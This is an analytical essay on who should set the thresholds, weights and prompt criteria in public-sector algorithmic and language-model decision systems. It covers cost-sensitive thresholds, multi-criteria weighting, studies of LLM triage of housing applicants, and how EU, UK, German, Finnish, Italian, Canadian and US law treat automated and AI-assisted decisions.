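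Douglas uses the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Institutions weigh these two kinds of error differently. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas contrasts emergency rooms, which admit many healthy people to avoid sending home someone with a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In the dioxin studies, a false alarm would impose needless costs on industry, and a missed effect would harm public health. Researchers who demand stronger evidence get fewer false alarms but more missed effects. They can reduce both only with a better study, and a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Deciding how much to spend on avoiding errors is therefore also a value judgement.

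Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements by only reporting a probability and leaving someone else to decide whether it is high enough, as many would claim to do. Reporting a probability of 0.3, he said, means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.3, on evidence that might be wrong. Douglas adds that reporting only a probability moves the value judgement back a level, where it is harder to discuss openly. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the wider argument. They hold that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that bringing those values in invites wishful thinking. But they separate the standard for accepting a scientific finding from the standard for acting on one. A threshold for opening an investigation is a standard for acting, so their critique gives an agency no reason to treat the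 threshold as a technical matter.

For public bodies, I would be inclined to say, were this a matter of taste, that either side could be right about laboratories.

An agency can act sensibly without settling that dispute. It can ask analysts to estimate each probability as honestly as they can and leave any caution to the threshold, where other people can see it. If analysts raise their estimates to be safe and the board then picks a low threshold for the same reason, the agency will have allowed for the same concern twice.

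The rat livers suggest that values affect even the labelling of a slide, and it is largely true that nobody can fully separate the facts in a system from the values. Douglas accepts that evidence and values are logically different but thinks they become inseparable in practice. A procedure for sorting them may therefore seem to rest on a false distinction, but it does not require the choices left to technical staff to be free of values. Its purpose is to expose the choices that affect people and assign each one to somebody entitled to make it. For instance, a regulator can decide that pathologists should count doubtful growths as tumours, even though the pathologists will still need judgement to say which growths are doubtful.

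A large system contains hundreds of small choices, and no minister can consider them all. Analysts can test the alternatives for each choice and refer it upwards if they would noticeably change who gets flagged or which option ranks first. They can make the remaining choices themselves and record them.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Once somebody has weighed the two kinds of error against each other, the threshold can be calculated. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule. Suppose an inspectorate must decide whether to act against a firm, and let p be the probability that the firm is in violation. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful action (a false positive) compared with leaving an innocent firm alone, and C_FN the cost of a missed violation (a false negative) compared with acting on it.

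If the inspectorate acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. It should act when doing nothing would cost more:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

**act if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

The costs need not be monetary; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so a board does not have to assign a number to each error separately. If it considers a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful action, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

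Suppose the inspectorate has 1,000 cases with calibrated scores. Of these, 600 score 0.05 and contain 30 violations, 300 score 0.3 and contain 90, and 100 score 0.9 and contain 90.

| Result | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Violations found | 180 | 90 |
| Cases wrongly flagged | 220 | 10 |
| Violations missed | 30 | 120 |

Both columns use the same model but different value choices, and their results differ only for the 300 cases in the middle. Flagging those cases finds 90 more violations but wrongly flags 210 more firms, which is worthwhile only if missing a violation is more than about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly flagging a firm. Board members who struggle to name a ratio may find it easier to say whether they would accept that trade-off.

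Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the threshold. The higher threshold classifies 870 cases correctly and the lower one only 750, but this comparison treats both errors as equally bad. Elkan notes that standard learning methods do the same, because they maximise accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A child protection agency that kept this default would treat a missed case of abuse and an unnecessary visit as equally bad. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They also warn that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. Researchers often prefer a measure called AUC, but it summarises how well a model separates the two groups across all possible thresholds, so it cannot show which threshold to use.

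The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools check this. To turn a score of 17 out of 20 into a probability, someone has to work out how often families with that score had the predicted outcome. The harm from a mistake can also vary from case to case, since wrongly closing a hospital ward does more harm than wrongly closing a café.

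People also make mistakes in adding up the costs. Elkan gives the example of a well-known German loan dataset, in which the published cost to the bank was higher for refusing a good customer than for refusing a bad one. The bank keeps the same money either way, so the two costs should have been equal. An agency would make a similar mistake if it counted the money recovered from a fraud as a gain and counted the same money again as the cost of missing the fraud.

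Some thresholds aren't called thresholds. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes guidelines in Allegheny County that strongly encourage call workers to open an investigation in the highest-scoring cases, and someone had to decide which scores counted as highest. A budget can also act as a threshold. If the inspectorate has staff for only 100 visits, it will flag the top 100 cases however serious its board considers missed violations, and whoever sets the budget ought to know that it has this effect.

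### Weighing one goal against another

A threshold divides cases on a single scale, but public-interest balancing involves several competing goals. Software often combines the scores for these goals by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a planning authority must choose between two sites for a power project and has scored each site out of ten for energy and for habitat.

| Site | Energy | Habitat | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
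|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The first pair of weights favours site A and the second favours site B, although the facts about both sites are unchanged. The ranking switches when energy's share of the weight passes three sevenths, or about 43%. An official who knows this figure can see what the decision depends on much more easily than one who knows only that A beat B by 1.2 points.

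The scoring scale matters as much as the weights. If a more lenient ecologist gave site A a 6 for habitat instead of a 4, site A would win by 6.9 to 6.4, even with the weights that favour habitat. The ecologist might have meant only that the damage was moderate. Somebody therefore needs to define what each score means before anyone chooses the weights.

Adding up scores also lets enough energy make up for any loss of habitat. A legislature that disagrees can set a minimum habitat score instead. A minimum of 5 would exclude site A in the original example, whatever the weights. The wetland regulation works this way, because a project that breaches the environmental guidelines never reaches the balancing stage.

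When an agency allocates a scarce resource, the form of its priority rule is another value judgement. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict ranking, which serves the top category fully before anyone else, with weighted shares, which reserve part of the budget for each category. If 100 places in supported housing were available for 100 people in high need, 200 in medium need and 300 in low need, strict ranking would give every place to the first group. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would house half of the first group, 15% of the second and about 7% of the third. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the ratio between different social groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as resources shrink. Strict ranking can still be right, since a hospital should probably treat the sickest first, but an agency that chose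 it when resources were plentiful might want to reconsider it after a budget cut.

### Instructions to a language model

With a language model, the value judgement may lie in what the prompt leaves out. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models pairs of homeless households and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce programme of longer-term accommodation and support. The prompt described the services but did not say whether need or likely benefit should count for more. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness, seven favoured the lower-risk household and one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured the higher-risk one. American homelessness services officially put the most vulnerable first, so most of the models applied a principle those services had not adopted.

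In a second experiment, two small models ranked real households in St. Louis from their questionnaire answers. When the researchers ran each model twice on the same data, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings also had almost no relationship to the official vulnerability scores. The researchers used small models because the confidential records could not leave their computers, and current models would probably be more consistent. But a model that consistently applied an unstated principle would still be using one that nobody had chosen. The official scoring system has faced criticism for bias and oversimplification, but Pokharel and colleagues observe that it at least came out of a political process.

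The remedy is to write the criteria into the prompt and have the right person approve them. "Rank these households by the harm they are likely to suffer without housing, and disregard how likely they are to keep it" leaves much less to the model than "prioritise these households". Vague terms need particular attention, as American officials' use of a short prompt to screen humanities grants later showed.

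Even detailed criteria do not remove the model's influence. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a federal rule about the foods that shops accepting food-aid benefits must stock. All four were about 93% to 96% accurate at telling support from opposition, but with open instructions they agreed on a comment's main theme only 1.4% of the time. A list of categories written by nutrition researchers raised this to 29.9%, though Najera and colleagues think the list suppressed the deeper disagreements without resolving them. Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did. An agency that checked only how accurately a model told support from opposition would not notice that its choice of model had affected which arguments its officials saw.

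### Who may choose, and how to record it

A legislature has the strongest claim to fix thresholds and weights, because it can settle a dispute between public interests for everyone and voters can remove its members. Most statutes include neither, so the choice belongs to whoever the statute puts in charge of the programme, usually a minister or the board of an independent regulator, who should consult the people affected first. Analysts can set out the consequences of each option. The supplier should not make the choice, but it does if the agency accepts its default settings. Where the law gives a particular official discretion to weigh each case, as with wetland permits, fixed weights from above would take that discretion away.

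*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found no good general guidance on setting thresholds, so it reviewed those used in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to look for common ground. It identifies three difficult trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty in all of these. Some regulators have nevertheless stated their answer openly. Douglas mentions that American agencies treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as the acceptable limit for chemicals that damage DNA.

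An agency can consult the public without asking about the value judgements in its system. Allegheny County called community engagement a priority and held six meetings about its screening tool. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers and a family court judge, along with advocacy groups and foundations. Presenters at the community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, which was a reasonable concern but a different question from how many unnecessary investigations the county should accept. Officials consulting on a threshold should show people the expected errors and ask which they would prefer.

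The public usually sees only a system's outputs, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out, and not how an agency set its criteria or dealt with errors. A written record can fill the gap. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they had made and those they might have made, so the record should include the rejected options. It should also be separate from the approval of the system's role, or the threshold may pass unnoticed with the rest of the paperwork. For the inspectorate, an entry could be as short as this:

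> The board set the threshold at 0.2 on 4 March. It considers one missed violation as bad as four wrongful actions. The expected errors per 1,000 cases are 220 wrongful flags and 30 missed violations. The board rejected a threshold of 0.8, for which the expected errors were 10 wrongful flags and 120 missed violations. The next review is in twelve months.

Officials need only the final ranking if an authorised body has fixed the weights. But if the law leaves the weighing to the official, a single ranking reflects someone else's judgement about the weights. The official should then see the underlying scores, the rankings under several defensible weightings and the weights at which the order changes. If one option comes first under all these weightings, the display can simply show that.

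Seeing alternatives may also help people think. In the study by Najera and colleagues, one annotator labelled 40 comments, looked at the models' labels, and then revised 21 of their own. Nine of the new labels expressed a reading that no model had offered in the first round. This is weak evidence, from one person, but it suggests that people who see rival readings can reconsider their own as well as copy what they see. However, offering several weightings lets an official pick whichever one supports a conclusion already reached, and two officials can treat identical applicants differently. Agencies that decide thousands of similar cases will usually do better to fix the weights centrally, if the law allows it, and let officials depart from them if they give reasons.

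### Values in Canada's AI register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, about 86% of which describe tools for government employees. It found four groups of values in the descriptions: efficiency and speed, accuracy and quality, fairness and accessibility, and safety. These values can conflict. Das and colleagues note that a tool that summarises live data for the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, offers speed but may be less accurate. Software that monitors users for unusual behaviour improves security but may intrude on privacy.

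Many entries emphasise efficiency and include little about uncertainty, human oversight or evaluation. The fields listed in the study include each system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and results, but none is for a threshold, a set of weights or the name of the person who chose them. This omission hardly matters for a translation tool, but it matters more for risk-scoring and triage systems, which, according to Das and colleagues, turn judgements that officers used to make from experience into formal rules and thresholds. Past case files also carry earlier officials' judgements into new systems. Das and colleagues call such data "frozen bureaucratic interpretations".

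Das and colleagues studied only descriptions of the systems, and their coding involved interpretation. Some departments may keep much better records internally, but outsiders cannot check. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search, which helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry does not make clear whether a flag is advice to the officer or automatically leads to further screening.

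## What the law requires a person to decide

The laws that apply to a flag also depend on whether it is advice to an officer or triggers a search by itself. Few statutes mention value judgements. Legislators have mostly regulated things that are easier to observe, such as whether a person took part, how much harm a mistake could do, or whether the law leaves the official a choice. Legislators and courts have used six main techniques, and many countries combine several.

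| Technique | What brings a decision under it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions | No meaningful human involvement, and a significant effect on a person | Advice that officials nearly always follow; decisions that use no personal data |
| Bans tied to discretion | Full automation where the law leaves a choice | Software that recommends how to choose |
| Support-only rules | Any use of AI in an administrative decision | How much of the judging the official really does |
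| Graded duties | The harm a decision could do | Minor decisions that turn on a value judgement |
| Oversight duties on systems | A use that appears on a statutory list | Uses that the list omits |
| General administrative law | Any decision by a public body | Failures that nobody discovers or can prove |

Suppose a planning officer receives a language model's recommendation to refuse a housing scheme because it would damage habitat, reads it for two minutes and signs the refusal. The model has weighed one public interest against another, but the officer has formally made the decision. The techniques differ considerably in how they treat this case.

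### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on authorisation by law. Dutch legislation, for instance, lets them automate decisions that a public task requires, as long as they do not use profiling (the automated evaluation of personal traits), so systems that apply fixed rules to large numbers of cases can continue.

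Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might take any system outside it by having an official sign the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score either. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would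 owe OQ the protections in Article 22.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to the country's public employment service within weeks. The service had planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which advisers would consider when deciding what support to offer. The court held that the estimate could count as an automated decision if advisers drew strongly on it, and sent the case back for further findings.

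The *SCHUFA* test is useful because it depends on what normally happens after a low score, not on who signs the decision. But the Court did not specify how often a score must be followed to meet the test, and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Officials who follow sound advice in 95% of cases look the same in the statistics as officials who have stopped reading it. The case concerned a numerical score. Its reasoning would apply equally well to a language model's written recommendation, although an agency could argue that prose leaves an official more room to disagree.

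Article 22 protects only identifiable people, and only in decisions based on personal data. If a company had applied to build the houses, the article would probably not cover the refusal, even if no human had looked at the application. The wildlife has no data protection rights, and the file contains no data about the families who might have lived in the houses. Much public-interest balancing therefore falls outside data protection law.

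The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which apply to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A public body may now automate most significant decisions about people, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask.

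These safeguards mostly help after the computer has decided, and only if people use them. As Samiul Huq points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), they also do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. (This is not the Huq who doubts that there should be a right to a human decision.) An agency can therefore lawfully either automate the decision and offer the safeguards, or involve an official meaningfully and have no duties under Article 22C. If its officials sign without thinking, the decisions legally count as automated and the safeguards are required, but an agency that believes its officials are meaningfully involved will probably not have set them up.

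### Will the EU change Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU had not amended Article 22 by early December 2026, but it may still do so. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the same decision.

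Member states resisted part of this. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) also appears to keep the right not to be subject to such decisions, while accepting the Commission's point about contracts. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February.

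The argument about contracts matters less to public bodies, which usually act under statute. Rewriting the article as a permission would matter more to them, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might give more leeway to an agency exercising a permission.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

European regulators have long held that a token human role does not count as human involvement in a decision. Their joint guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, call for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Courts have asked for evidence of this. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before the company deactivated drivers' accounts. The court found that the staff's role in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, and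 treated those decisions as automated.

British legislation now includes the test. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, which has parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, defines the term in the same way and requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was the product of profiling. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against a claim that a human decided, which brings British law fairly close to *SCHUFA*.

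The police rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, whereas the general rules cover any legal or similarly significant effect. A police force may also withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so in these cases the law accepts human judgement after the decision instead of before it.

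The Act allows the Secretary of State to specify by regulations, which Parliament must approve, that certain types of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Article 22D contains a similar power. A minister could use such a power to declare that spending two minutes on a recommendation is always or never enough.

The ICO published its draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 and had probably not finalised it by early December. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records that a new body took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Agencies can use the draft to see how the regulator reads the law, but it will probably change.

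The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so guidance is clearly needed. However, the draft guidance could leave a large gap. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, it excludes systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as software that accepts or declines payment cards by type. This is sensible for payment cards, but for benefits it could exclude a program that refuses everyone above an income limit, even if its designers had misread the statute. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people, relied on simple arithmetic of this kind.

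The test also applies to the decision as a whole, without separating questions of fact from value judgements. The planning officer might spend an hour on the file instead of two minutes, correct the site boundary, reject a doubtful flood estimate, and then adopt the model's ranking of the habitat above the homes. Most courts would probably call that meaningful involvement, even though the value judgement came from the model.

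### Bans tied to discretion

Germany and Finland come closest to writing the distinction between rules and value judgements into law. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is latitude in applying a vague term, which courts review only to a limited extent, as when examiners grade a candidate's answers. The wetland permit decision would fail at least one of these conditions.

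A related provision, in section 24, deals with the unforeseen considerations that worry defenders of individual justice. An authority that uses automation must take account of relevant facts that a person puts forward, even if the automated process would have missed them. People can therefore bring an unusual case to an official's attention, but only if an official reads what they submit.

The German ban has several limits. It covers only fully automated decisions, so the planning officer's signature is enough to avoid it. Other statutes can depart from it, and German tax and social security law allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Lawyers can disagree about whether a particular provision leaves any discretion. A legislature can make a decision suitable for automation by removing the discretion from the law, as the Dutch did with speeding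 fines. The ban would not prevent this, but it would require the legislature to do it openly.

Under Finland's 2023 rules, whether a decision can be automated depends on the individual case as well as the legal provision. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in matters of that kind needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. For example, an official could decide whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. None of the other laws discussed here divides a single decision between a person and a machine to the same extent.

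Automated decisions in Finland must follow processing rules that people have drawn up from the applicable law. This excludes a machine-learning model that derives its criteria from past cases, however accurate it is. The authority must document the rules and formally approve the system before using it. People can generally ask for a free review of the outcome, and a person must decide that review.

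The Finnish approach depends on how honestly an agency judges its own caseload, and an agency with a long backlog has an incentive to conclude that few cases need individual attention. The approach also regulates only automatic decisions, so an official who asks a language model to assess the claimant's excuse and copies its answer may comply with these provisions, although doing so might still breach officials' general duties.

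### Support-only rules

In Italy, by contrast, Article 14 of Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. Administrations must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person who decides, and that person alone remains responsible for the outcome. The article applies whether or not the decision uses personal data, has a serious effect or involves discretion, so it clearly covers the planning officer.

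The rule builds on two 2019 judgments by Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State. A school reform had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, sending some to distant provinces without an explanation they could follow. In April the court accepted the use of algorithms but held that an administration cannot hand its discretion to software, and so must exercise that discretion when designing the tool. In December it set out a principle of non-exclusivity, under which the process must include someone who can check, confirm or refute the automatic result.

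In the December judgment, the court also found no reason in principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion. An Italian authority may therefore use an algorithm for a discretionary decision if a person can overrule it, whereas under section 35a a German authority may not fully automate such a decision, however carefully its staff review the results afterwards. The Italian position better reflects how much officials already rely on software, but it depends entirely on the quality of the human contribution, which Article 14 does not define. Administrations must provide training and take technical and organisational measures, but the law provides no extra money for this.

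Article 15, on the courts, is more precise. It reserves for the judge every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. A judge who copied a model's assessment of the evidence would breach this rule even after thinking carefully about the ruling. Article 14 has no such list for administrators, so the planning officer could let the model do the weighing and claim to have used it as support. The officer would still be solely responsible for that weighing.

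### Duties that rise with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, sets duties according to the impact of the decision. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little effect on people's rights, health or economic interests, or on the environment, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very large, irreversible effects. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

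The directive also covers systems that assess a client to help an official decide, which many automated-decision laws do not. It is therefore a broader check on advice than Article 22, and it requires departments to give notice, explain decisions and offer recourse. But it is a government policy, not a statute, so a department that ignores it answers first to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it.

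The scoring method affects who decides. A raw score above 50% on the questionnaire puts a system at level III or higher, where a human must make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, the score is reduced by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then fall to about 47%, which is level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards with lighter duties is reasonable, but departments also earn points for allowing humans to override the system. A department could therefore avoid the requirement for a human final decision partly by promising that humans could intervene.

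Impact is also an imperfect guide to where value judgements lie. Choosing between a youth club and a community garden for a small grant has modest, reversible effects, so a department might automate the choice at level I or II, even though someone needs to decide what the money is for. A large pension payment matters far more to the recipient but may follow from a fixed formula. People have good reason to want more care over the pension because a mistake would hurt more, but that care is mostly checking.

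The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the current US federal rules in a memorandum in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Because the test concerns how the agency uses the output, a system can count as high-impact even if an official makes the final decision. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply unless they obtain a waiver.

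"Principal basis" is similar to the EU Court's idea of drawing strongly on a score. Under either standard, an agency can say that the model's recommendation was one consideration among many, and outsiders will find this hard to disprove. The rules are also easy to change, since this memorandum replaced one that the previous administration issued about a year earlier.

### Duties to build and staff oversight

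Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

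Article 26 adds an explicit duty to equip the reviewer, which data protection law lacks. An agency that gave its officials two minutes per case would struggle to show that it had supported them. However, the Act sets no minimum time, and regulators' practical advice on review is more detailed than the statute. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight, doubts that people can reliably do what such policies expect.

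These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, European agencies must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, their national law and any of these duties they adopt early.

The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, as well as many uses in policing, migration and the courts. It does not mention planning or environmental permits. The planning officer's model would therefore probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26, although it weighs public interests more openly than a benefits calculator. The Act also exempts some systems on the list that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A tool that summarises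 objections to a housing scheme may seem only to prepare material, but which objections it includes can influence the result.

Overseeing a system is also a different job from being responsible for a decision. An overseer who watches for malfunctions and leaves alone any recommendation that looks sound could be fully complying with Article 14. Most outputs that weigh interests questionably will not look like malfunctions.

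### When an official signs

General administrative law applies to all of these decisions, including those the newer statutes do not cover. Judges developed it to deal with rigid policies, overbearing advisers and ministers who did not read their papers, and most of it is easy to apply to software. The clearest examples are English cases.

Officials must not fetter their discretion by committing in advance to a policy that allows no exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused to fund any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. An authority may adopt such a rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency can probably use a threshold in a scoring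 system to guide its officials on the same basis. But if the software gives them no way to depart from the threshold, a court could find that they have stopped exercising the discretion the statute gave them.

Officials must also not let someone else decide for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the decision because the Minister of Agriculture had in effect made it. The case is a close parallel to that of the planning officer, who also weighed development against the existing value of the land. Officials may take advice, and often should, but they may not treat it as settling a matter that the law entrusts to them.

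Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have accepted that civil servants may lawfully decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to software, which holds no post in the department and cannot be disciplined.

A strict requirement that a human make the decision can also work against citizens. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third judge objected that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.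 The majority's rule keeps decisions with officials, but it also lets an agency refuse to honour a letter its software generated.

### The duty to inquire

English law also requires an official to find out enough to make the decision properly. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out a plan to replace them. It had little time to arrange the selection, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan.

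Samiul Huq explains that Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had addressed the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister lost the case because he had not informed himself adequately. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

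Both parts of the test apply readily to AI. A child protection officer who treats a prediction of entry into foster care as a finding that a child is in danger has answered the wrong question, even if the prediction is accurate. On the information part of the test, Samiul Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry should go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

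In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the court held that the public authority decides, in the first instance, what inquiries to make. The court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, so a claimant must show more than that further inquiry would have been sensible. This is a version of the *Wednesbury* standard, the traditional English test of unreasonableness, which gives public bodies a great deal of latitude.

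Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Samiul Huq discusses, thinks this may be too lenient for AI. Craig would expect an authority to find out more when AI plays a large part in its decision, and suggests that courts look more closely at cases where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already address these concerns, because what an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances. If it relies substantially on an AI system's recommendation, the system's reliability may become central to whether the decision is rational. The authority would then have to inquire further, even though the threshold for judicial intervention stays the same.

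The two approaches would most often lead to different results when an agency made some inquiries but not many. Suppose an agency read the supplier's accuracy report but never tested the system on its own cases. Under the existing standard, a judge would ask whether any reasonable authority could have stopped there, and might well say yes if other authorities had done the same. Craig's approach would let the judge examine more directly whether the inquiry was good enough. Samiul Huq's approach has the practical advantage that a claimant can use it now, without persuading a higher court to change the law. Under it, a court would rule against an agency that made no inquiries, but probably not against many that made limited ones.

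In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The existing legal duty therefore becomes more demanding as the room for judgement grows, which helps in cases of public-interest balancing. Canada's levels instead rise with the impact of the decision.

The meaning of reliability is less clear when the system recommends how to weigh the interests. An officer can check how often the model's flood forecasts came true, but there is no record of correct answers on how to weigh homes against habitat. The officer could still check which criteria the model received, whether rewording the question changes its answer, and how it treats comparable sites. These checks could reveal an unstable or badly instructed model, but they could not show that its weighing was right. An officer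 who had made all of them might still have let the model decide. A claimant would then have to argue improper delegation, as in *Lavender*, and prove what the officer was thinking.

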